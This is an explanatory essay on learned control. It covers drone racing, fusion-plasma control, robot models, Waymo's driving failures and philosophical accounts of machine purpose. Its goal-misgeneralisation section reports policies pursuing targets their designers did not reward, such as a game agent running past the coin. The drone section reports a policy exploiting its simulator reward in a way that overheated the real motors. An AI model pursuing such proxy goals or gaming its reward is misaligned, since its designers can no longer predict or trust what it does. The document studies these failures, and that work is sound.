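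Swift has a camera that takes 30 images a second and an inertial sensor that measures the drone's motion 200 times a second. One neural network finds the corners of the gates in each image. Software compares these with a stored map of the track to work out where the drone is, and a Kalman filter combines the result with a second estimate based on the drone's motion. The learned policy is a small network that receives 31 numbers describing the drone's state, the position of the next gate and the previous action. A hundred times a second, it outputs the total thrust and the rates at which the drone should rotate. An ordinary PID controller then turns these into commands for the four motors, so Swift still contains a good deal of hand-written control.

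The policy learned to fly in a simulator. At each step, it was rewarded mainly for how much closer the drone had moved to the next gate. It was also rewarded for keeping the gate in the camera's view and for flying smoothly, and it lost 5 points for a crash. With a hundred simulated drones flying at once, the policy went through 100 million steps in 50 minutes on one workstation. At a hundred steps a second, that is more than 11 days of flying.

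Real drones do not behave exactly like simulated ones, so the researchers flew Swift around the real track for about 50 seconds while an external camera system measured its true position. They used the differences to make the simulator's physics and sensor errors more realistic, then trained the policy further. This step was very important. In simulated tests with realistic errors, none of the three alternative methods could complete a lap. Two of them also used reinforcement learning, so learning from reward was not enough by itself.

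According to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*, Swift raced in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport. It faced three champions, Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper, who had a week to practise on the track. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Opponent's best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanover | 9 | 5 | 17.956 s |
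| Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 18.746 s |
| Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 21.160 s |

Swift's best time was 17.465 seconds, about half a second faster than anyone else's. Its 15 wins in 25 races are weaker evidence that it was the better racer, because an evenly matched racer would win at least 15 about one time in five. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting a gate, four from colliding with its opponent, and only two from being slower.

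Swift also had advantages that did not come from learning. It responded to what it sensed in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure accelerations that a pilot on the ground can't feel. The pilots' cameras, though, delivered four times as many images a second as Swift's.

The most interesting difference was in the split-S, a manoeuvre in which the drone flies through an upper gate and dives back through a lower one. The human pilots were faster than Swift at the beginning and end of the manoeuvre but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had optimised its path over a longer period, while human pilots plan only about one gate ahead. Their hypothesis is what one would expect from a learning method that credits early actions for later rewards.

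Swift's designers wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for flying quickly through gates, whether or not it won. Its policy also received no information about the other drone. Human pilots with a clear lead often slow down to reduce the risk of a crash. Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, so it may have risked too much when it was ahead and too little when it was behind.

### The Abu Dhabi races

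The Zurich researchers ran Swift's races at their own facility and used an external tracking system to prepare for them. In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League held a competition that removed both advantages. The organisers built the drones and the track, allowed only one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, and prohibited external tracking throughout. The hall was 100 metres long, and each race consisted of two laps of 11 gates.

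A team from Delft University of Technology won the main event, a time trial for autonomous drones, and then a knockout tournament against human pilots. The university called this the first time a drone had beaten human pilots in an international racing competition. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system worked.

Its policy is small, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons and roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers in all. It runs on the drone's flight controller 500 times a second and receives 24 numbers describing the drone's own state and the next two gates. Unlike Swift's policy, it sends commands directly to the four motors, with no PID controller in between.

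The reward resembled Swift's, with extra penalties for spinning fast and for passing through a gate off-centre. An early version of the policy kept switching the motors between minimum and maximum power. This earned good rewards in the simulator but overheated the real motors, so the researchers also penalised large, sudden changes in the motor commands.

The Delft researchers also dealt with the gap between simulation and reality differently. At the start of each simulated run, the program randomly changed physical properties of the drone, such as its drag and motor strength, usually by up to 40 or 50%. A policy that flies well across all these simulated drones has a good chance of flying the real one. Kaufmann and colleagues had tried a version of this method as one of their three alternatives, without success. The Delft result shows that it can work, at least when engineers have first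 fitted the simulator to data from real flights.

The team trained several policies with different trade-offs between speed and reliability. The slowest completed 88.4% of its 43 flights. The one that won the time trial completed five of seven, and both of its crashes happened because hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g. The engineers fixed this with a hand-written rule. When the accelerometer reading differs too much from the prediction of a physical model of the drone, the software uses the prediction instead.

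The drone finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds. Two human pilots who raced each other in a separate heat took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds. The published results give no times for the drone's three opponents in the heats they lost to it, or for the drone itself in the final. The drone was clearly faster, but three heats are too few to show much about how often it would win a longer contest. It was also much faster than most of its autonomous rivals, with a top speed of about 100 km/h. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), a paper from another team that reached the podium in several categories, reports a top speed of 43.2 km/h in the main event.

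In the next contest, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim beat TII Racing's drone by five heats to four in a best-of-nine final. TII Racing is a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that its drone had recorded the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds against 12.832 for the Delft team.

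Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that in the early heats, Kim often let the drone take the lead, flew carefully behind it and benefited when it crashed. In the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Kim said afterwards that he had been so nervous he "couldn't even breathe". The drone had no nervousness to control, but it also couldn't tell that a slower, safer lap might be enough to win.

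Racing several autonomous drones together remains difficult. In 2025, the Delft drone could not detect other drones and flew into one, finishing third. The Delft team won the main multi-drone race in 2026, but in one four-drone race at that event, two drones hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course, and only one finished. The Drone Champions League has announced a contest between autonomous drones in Columbus, Ohio, for November 2026.

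### What a frozen policy can adjust to

Swift did not learn during its races. Its policy network was already trained when it was loaded onto the drone, and the network's weights no longer changed. Butlin notes that engineers sometimes train a system until it performs well enough, then run it "frozen", with no further learning.

They have good reasons to do so. Learning by trial requires mistakes, and mistakes that are harmless in a simulator can damage equipment in a hangar. Further training can also destroy earlier skills. Butlin describes a program that learned to play Atari video games as well as humans but lost its ability to play one game when it trained on another. If a policy keeps changing, tests of an earlier version are also a poor guide to what the current one will do.

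A frozen policy still responds to any change that shows up in its inputs. If a gust pushes the drone left, the next estimate of its position is further left, and the same network produces different motor commands. A PID controller's formula never changes either, yet the controller raises the heater's power when the weather turns cold. Some learned policies also have a memory of recent inputs, so they can detect during a single run that the floor is slippery, for example, and move differently without any change to the network.

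A policy can also cope with variation that its training covered, and sometimes with a little more. During the Delft drone's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds at times differed from the standard model by 30% or more, but the drone stayed stable and finished.

A learned system can fail in conditions that its training left out. Swift's vision system relied on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. Human pilots can crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies, but Swift had not been trained to do this. More than two years after Swift's results were published, a researcher from TII Racing named the same two weaknesses, along with disturbances from other drones nearby. The Delft system depends on gates being rectangular, whereas a human pilot could fly through a round one without preparation.

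The drone also can't learn from one heat to the next. After a crash, its camera often pointed in a slightly different direction. The Delft engineers would then fly a lap with one of their safer policies and run a program that compared where the gates appeared in the images with where they should have been. The program corrected the camera angles to within about one degree. The system as a whole adapted only because people arranged the practice lap and ran the program.

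### Learned control of fusion plasma

The same approach used on the drone also works on a tokamak, a ring-shaped device that confines plasma with magnetic fields. Plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. The plasma in a tokamak is unstable, so a controller has to adjust the magnets continuously. Engineers traditionally design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape.

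Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced separate controllers with a single learned policy. They trained it in a simulator, then ran it without further training on a tokamak in Lausanne, where it set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several different shapes, and briefly held two separate plasmas at once. The researchers specified the shapes through the reward, and the policy learned how to produce them during training.

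Later work has used the method to avoid instabilities as well as to hold the plasma's shape. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues first trained a network to predict tearing instabilities, which can abruptly end the reaction. They then rewarded a policy for keeping the plasma's pressure high while the predicted risk stayed low, and tested it on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. Training rewards such a policy for low predicted risk, so how well it avoids instabilities depends on how accurate the predictor is.

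### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model is meant to do many jobs, whereas the drone and the tokamak controller each do one. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces movements of a robot's arms and hands. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from huge numbers of images and texts, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Most of this training is supervised learning, in which the operator's recorded movement is treated as the correct answer.

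Large models are slow, but a hand closing on a glass needs frequent corrections. In 2025 the robot company Figure addressed this with Helix, a system with two parts. A model with seven billion adjustable numbers processes the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second and condenses them into a list of numbers that represents what the robot should do. A much smaller network, with 80 million adjustable numbers, uses this list and the latest images to send out movement commands 200 times a second, or about 25 times for each update from the larger model. The small network can respond at once if somebody nudges the glass, but a change of plan has to wait for the larger model's next update.

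In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, also from 2025, one model reasons about the task and writes out steps in ordinary language, and a second model turns each step into movement. People can read this plan, unlike the list of numbers inside Helix, but the robot's movements may not follow it.

Developers' demonstrations tend to show these robots at their best, but independent tests have found some of the models fragile. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei and colleagues (2025) tested several models that did well on a standard set of simulated tasks, changing details such as the camera angle and the robot's starting position. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Rewording the instructions made little difference because the models often ignored them altogether. In the original tests, the scene alone had been enough to indicate which task to perform.

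This was a test in simulation, and later models may do better. But it shows how easily one can wrongly conclude from a robot's success that it followed an instruction. If one of these models put a cup in the sink after being told to, an observer would have to give it a different instruction in the same scene to find out whether it had followed the first.

### When the learned target is not the rewarded one

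A similar problem arises with goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The policy received a reward only for getting the coin, which was at the far right end of every training level.

The researchers then froze the policy and moved the coin to random places. The character still jumped over gaps and avoided monsters skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded.

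Temporal-difference learning shows how this can happen. During training, every action that brought the character closer to the coin also brought it closer to the end of the level. Those actions received the same credit whether the goal was to "get the coin" or "go right", so although the reward was correct, nothing in the training favoured the first goal over the second. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in even a few per cent of the training levels, the failure became much rarer.

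CoinRun alone doesn't show that the policy had a goal, because a mere habit of moving right that also responds to obstacles would look much the same. Another experiment in the same paper is harder to explain in this way. The policy earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were more chests than keys. In tests with more keys than chests, it went on collecting keys it had no use for. The keys were in different places each time, so a habit of moving in one direction would not have been enough to find them.

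In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues examined a network that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. The researchers found 11 parts of the network that tracked the cheese's location. By altering the activity in these parts, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose, without retraining the network or moving the cheese.

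This network pursued different targets in different mazes, which suggests that a learned policy may not have one true goal. The result also shows that researchers can sometimes find and change a target inside a network, which is much better evidence than behaviour alone that the target helps produce the behaviour.

Better training can reduce the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for levels where the policy fell furthest short of the best possible score, then trained the policy on those levels. Such a search should find levels with the coin in an unusual place. The method made goal misgeneralisation less common than training on randomly chosen levels did, but did not eliminate it. It also works only if the program can generate levels that reveal the problem, which is much easier for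 a video game than for a city street.

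## How does a self-driving taxi perceive and decide, and where does it fail?

Unlike a racing drone, which flies a track its engineers have already mapped, with gates that stay still, a taxi has to predict what other people on the road will do next. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports that its taxis crash far less often than human drivers. But they have driven past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off, and kept doing so after Waymo installed a software fix.

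### One braking decision

Suppose a Waymo taxi is travelling at 25 mph when a cyclist riding near the kerb ahead approaches a parked van. The cyclist is not yet in the taxi's path but will soon have to stop or swing out around the van.

The taxi senses the cyclist with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras capture colour and detail, such as an outstretched arm, but measure distance only indirectly. Lidar measures distance precisely. Radar, which uses radio waves, gives a coarser picture but measures speed directly and works better in rain and fog. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder", a neural network that combines data from all three sensors over time. The encoder outputs detected objects and lists of numbers that summarise the scene for other parts of the system.

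A second network, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, handles rare or complicated scenes that call for general knowledge, which might include a handwritten detour sign. Waymo (2026) explains that such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to drive alone, so this one only supplies "hints" to the rest of the system. Braking for a cyclist depends mainly on the faster part of the system. Figure's Helix robot is similarly divided between a slow model and a fast one.

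Both networks send their outputs to a "world decoder". A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows that the decoder produces both predictions about other road users and the taxi's own driving actions. In this example, the cyclist is likely either to stop behind the van or to swing out into the lane. If swinging out would cross the taxi's path, the taxi can start to brake while the lane ahead is still empty. A controller that responded only to objects already in the lane would have to wait until the cyclist entered it.

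A separate program checks that the chosen path is safe before the taxi follows it. The taxi then brakes, which changes what the sensors measure next. If the cyclist stops behind the van, the predictions change and the taxi can speed up again.

According to Gravell's *Waymo AI*, Waymo treats driving as a large reinforcement learning problem, in which a simulator supplies the situations and a "critic" scores the driving. The company first trains large models, then uses them to teach smaller ones that are fast enough to run in a car. It has also built a generative model that produces artificial camera and lidar images for the simulator (Waymo, 2026). In one example, the simulation starts from a real event and continues with generated images as the taxi evades a vehicle driving the wrong way. In simulation, the system can practise situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage on a real street.

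This outline is incomplete because Waymo keeps its code, trained networks and scoring rules private. Outsiders can't check, for example, how the system weighs a small risk to a cyclist against a smoother ride. Gravell could say only that the final safety check is "presumably not learned". Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, judged that the company had revealed just "a little more" about how its system works. The outline does show that the taxi acts on predicted events, which is relevant to whether its braking is intentional but doesn't settle the question.

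Tesla uses cameras without lidar, so its system has to infer distances from images. Its engineers take an "end-to-end" approach, training a single neural network to turn images into driving commands. They don't have to decide in advance which facts about the scene one part should pass to the next, but it can be harder to find out whether a mistake came from detecting, predicting or planning. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that Waymo's vision-language model resembles the systems that Tesla and the British company Wayve describe, and that the main difference is that Waymo adds the sensor fusion encoder for fast reactions.

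### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, is investigating the crash. Its preliminary findings appear in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

The taxi was travelling at 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a stretch with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet earlier. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved to the front of it, and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The taxi braked but hit her near its right headlight, after she had crossed most of its width from the left. She fell, walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. The taxi stopped almost immediately.

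A short calculation shows how little room there was. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes, and a is how strongly it brakes. A speed of 17 mph is 7.6 metres per second. Suppose the taxi needed 0.2 seconds to start braking, then slowed by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road:

d = 7.6 × 0.2 + 7.6² / (2 × 7) = 1.5 + 4.1 = 5.6 metres

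A human driver who took one second to react would need 11.7 metres. The NTSB has not said how far away the girl was when the taxi could first detect her, or how fast it was going when it hit her. If she came into view four metres ahead, the same assumptions give these results:

| Taxi's initial speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed on impact |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 5.6 m | about 11 mph |
| 15 mph | 4.6 m | about 6 mph |
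| 10 mph | 2.3 m | stops in time |

The human driver would have hit her at the full 17 mph, before touching the brake. A fast reaction therefore helps a great deal, but so does driving slowly before a hazard appears. Since the taxi could not count on detecting a child behind a large vehicle, its only option was to slow down further on the assumption that a child was likely to be there.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, is examining whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was close to a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo said the child "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV. That is consistent with the NTSB's findings, but it doesn't establish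 whether the taxi was cautious enough. NHTSA wrote that the SUV was double-parked, whereas the NTSB, which had video of the crash, describes it as part of the queue.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with that of human drivers

One collision is little evidence of how safe the taxis are overall. Waymo's latest comparison covers more than 270 million miles that its taxis drove without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo lists about 92 million of these miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

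Waymo uses the average crash rate of human drivers in the same areas to estimate how many crashes they would have had over the distance its taxis drove. It counts every crash that involved one of its taxis, whoever was at fault. In an earlier description, Waymo says that the human figures cover surface streets, not freeways, and that its own data follow the timetable for the crash reports NHTSA requires.

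Waymo publishes the reduction as a percentage and as a number of crashes, which is enough to calculate the approximate totals:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's taxis | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The reduction in injury crashes is far too large to be due to chance. The figure for serious injuries is less precise because it depends on only about three crashes. But even if Waymo would typically have nine such crashes over this distance, the reduction would still be about 84%.

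Waymo did this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, though outsiders have checked some of its work. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. Quartz (2026) adds that the research includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

Critics mostly question how far the results apply. According to Quartz, analysts object that the taxis drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete.

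It is also too early to draw firm conclusions about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash for every 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect only about three in the distance Waymo has covered. The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving cars with worn brakes. The comparison is good evidence that replacing average drivers with these taxis prevents injuries in these cities, but weaker evidence that the taxis drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

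Crash rates also leave out a car that breaks the law without hitting anyone.

### Why the taxis drove past school buses

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm when children are getting on or off. Drivers behind it must stop, and so must oncoming drivers on most undivided roads, because children may be about to cross.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the taxi stopped, then turned slightly right to avoid the front corner of the bus and left to pass in front of it. It passed the bus's extended crossing arm, close to students who were getting off, then drove down the other side of the bus, past the stop sign. A local television station broadcast video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation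 on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the regulator thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo on 24 November that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 school bus safety violations (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one of them, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations.

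Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December and filed it five days later. None had to go to a garage, because Waymo had already updated their software between 5 and 17 November. The company explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The taxis had two relevant instructions: to remain stopped for a school bus with its signals on, and to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. These instructions had not caused this problem before a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, a taxi that had stopped or was stopping for a bus sometimes wrongly determined that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The later update gave remaining stopped for the bus priority over getting out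 of its way.

On this account, the taxis had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly. They broke the law because they wrongly predicted what the bus was about to do, and nothing in the system aimed to break it. The engineers had changed the predictions but neither instruction, and an old instruction then produced a new behaviour that tests of the earlier version could not have revealed.

Other recalls show that detecting a hazard doesn't guarantee the right response. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its taxis might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they had detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers taxis that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo attributed this to the taxis failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

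Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the school-bus fault. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. He added that high safety standards also meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

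CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to stop running its taxis while children were travelling to and from school. Peña argued that the taxis were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter, because human drivers also encounter far more school buses than Waymo's taxis do. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

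In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what rule a company should use to decide when to stop operating, once there is proof that its cars are committing offences that police would ticket a human driver for. He points out that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars. This is a strong point, because a good overall crash record doesn't explain why the taxis had to run near school buses before Waymo had shown that the fix worked.

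### A wrong answer from a remote worker

By late January 2026, Waymo's taxis had committed at least two dozen violations in Austin, including at least four since the November update. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) details preliminary findings about one incident, whose cause looks quite different from the fault behind the recall.

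At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. It was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms. The weather was clear. A Waymo taxi with no passengers, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The taxi sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance service, whose workers give driverless cars information or advice from a distance. While the taxi waited, another human driver passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

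When the taxi's system was uncertain about something that mattered to its next action, it sought the missing information before moving, which a thermostat or Swift cannot do. That is a more sophisticated response to uncertainty than acting on the best guess, but it made the taxi's behaviour depend on a person's judgement. In this case, the taxi would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was without asking.

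One way to reduce this risk is to treat a worker's answer as evidence that could be wrong. Suppose the taxi's own sensors indicate a 70% chance that the signals are on, and remote workers give the right answer 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.11

An 11% chance of driving past children who may be about to cross is still a good reason to wait or ask a second person. The NTSB has not published how confident the taxi was, how the reply affected its decision, or why the worker gave that answer.

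In its December letter, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to explain the role of remote workers and what criteria they or the car use to decide whether to pass a stopped bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote workers. The workers' involvement also makes it unclear whether the car alone decided to pass the bus.

Remote workers have other duties. After the Santa Monica collision, one called the emergency services and later directed the taxi to move to the kerb.

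### The recall query of November 2026

The violations continued into the spring. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that a taxi passed a bus on 25 March while students were getting on and off. The NTSB was also reviewing cases in Austin in which Waymo's cars drove past lowered railway barriers and went the wrong way on a university campus.

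On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the software fix was adequate. It did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA will also investigate what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March.

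The regulator's finding is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and almost a year had passed since the fix, so most of the incidents could have come after it even if they had become much less frequent. Some may also have had other causes, as the one on 12 January apparently did. Waymo's reply is just as hard to assess, because a taxi can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

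We can't tell whether the violations became rarer without knowing how many there were, and how many stopped buses the taxis met, both before and after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential. If the regulator concludes that the fix was inadequate, it can demand a new or wider recall.

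## Does steering towards a target make something an agent?

A thermostat holds a room near 20 °C, a racing drone heads for the next gate, and a self-driving taxi drives to an address. All three correct themselves when something pushes them off target. Some scientists have argued this is enough to give a machine a purpose. Many philosophers think an agent must also have learned its behaviour or keep itself in existence through what it does. The dispute is about minimal agency, the least that separates an agent from a mere mechanism, and acting for reasons, as people do, probably takes more.

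### Purpose as negative feedback

The classic argument that steering gives a machine a purpose is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. They called behaviour "purposeful" if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, explains that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The essay became central to cybernetics, a new field that studied control in animals and machines together.

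Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow denied that every machine is purposeful. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's hands do not move towards any final condition. People can use a gun for a purpose or fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is different because signals from the target keep correcting its course. This is negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour and limits any movement that would overshoot the goal.

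They called this kind of behaviour "teleological". Teleology means explaining something by the end it serves, and scientists had come to distrust it because it seemed to require a later event to cause an earlier one. Feedback doesn't require that. A heater comes on because the room is at 19.5 °C now, not because it will be warmer in eight minutes.

Rosenblueth and colleagues drew some of their support from medicine. When a patient with a diseased cerebellum tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings back and forth more and more widely until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects swings around its target in the same way. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, so one analysis would cover both the patient and the machine.

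The essay also ranks purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, which means predicting one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's. The essay does not discuss thermostats, but an ordinary one would belong with the amoeba. A taxi that predicts both a cyclist's path and its own would belong with the stone-thrower.

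Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the 1943 essay's definitions. It counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a motionless object "behaves" whenever something moves past it. It also left "correlation" undefined. In the ordinary sense, any two things that stand in some mutual relation are correlated, so a stone that rolls downhill ends up in a definite correlation with the valley floor. Taylor doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The ship seems to be the torpedo's obvious goal, for example, because we already know why navies build torpedoes.

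In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, a reply to a critic of their earlier paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human drove it or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it (quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*).

This largely answers Taylor. If the man dodges left, the car turns left whether the driver or the controls are steering, so an observer who knows nothing about the car's owner can tell from its movements that it is following the man. A rolling stone would not adjust like this. But the driver and the controls may still differ in other situations. If the car broke down, the driver might get out and continue on foot, while the controls would at most keep steering.

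The 1943 definition is also hard to apply when the target is absent. Someone can search her house for keys that she left at work. Her search has a purpose, but she receives no signals from the keys. The natural fix is to measure the error against a target stored inside the system, as a thermostat does with its set point, but this raises the question of whose target it is.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that accounts based on feedback leave out the agent, because a goal must come from an agent we can ascribe it to. A knife is for cutting only because its makers and users want it to cut, and one could say the same of the thermostat's 20 °C target. This objection works well against the thermostat but less well against learned policies. In the CoinRun experiment, the character ran past the coin to the end of the level, a target its designers had not chosen.

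Even if the feedback account survives these objections, it is only an account of purpose. To be an account of agency as well, it needs the further premise that anything with this kind of purpose is an agent, which the 1943 essay does not claim.

### Beliefs, goals and useful descriptions

Perhaps it doesn't matter where a target came from, as long as describing the system as having one is useful. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in 1979 that one can ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, such as that the room is too cold, too hot or about right. He thought this very simple case would help clarify what it means to ascribe beliefs to more complicated machines, though he did not think anyone needs this language to understand thermostats.

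Daniel Dennett developed a general theory along these lines. We can predict what a system will do from its physics or its design, but it is often much easier to treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what it should do given those. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move by tracing the electrical activity in the computer, but a decent player often can by assuming that the program wants to capture the queen.

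In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung uses Dennett's idea to define the simplest kind of goal. A system has a goal of this kind if attributing it helps to predict, understand or control the system's behaviour, even if the system has no deeper cognitive state. A table has no goals by this test because it does not do anything. A pocket calculator has none either, because it does not keep seeking or maintaining any state. Saying that it "wants" to calculate correctly adds nothing to a description of how it works.

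The thermostat is a borderline case. Saying that it "wants" the room to be at 20 °C correctly predicts that the heater will come on after someone opens a window, but the rule "on at 19.5, off at 20.5" predicts this just as easily. If a lamp under the sensor keeps the heater off, one can say that the thermostat falsely "believes" the room is warm, but one can only know this from what the sensor reads, so talking about belief is just a longer way of stating the rule.

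Talking about goals is far more useful with Swift, the drone that beat three human champions. Nobody can follow the network that serves as its policy by eye, but a spectator could predict most of what they would see by assuming that Swift is trying to get through the gates as fast as possible. The goal has to be chosen carefully, because a spectator who assumed that Swift was trying to win would expect it to slow down when it had a safe lead, which it never did.

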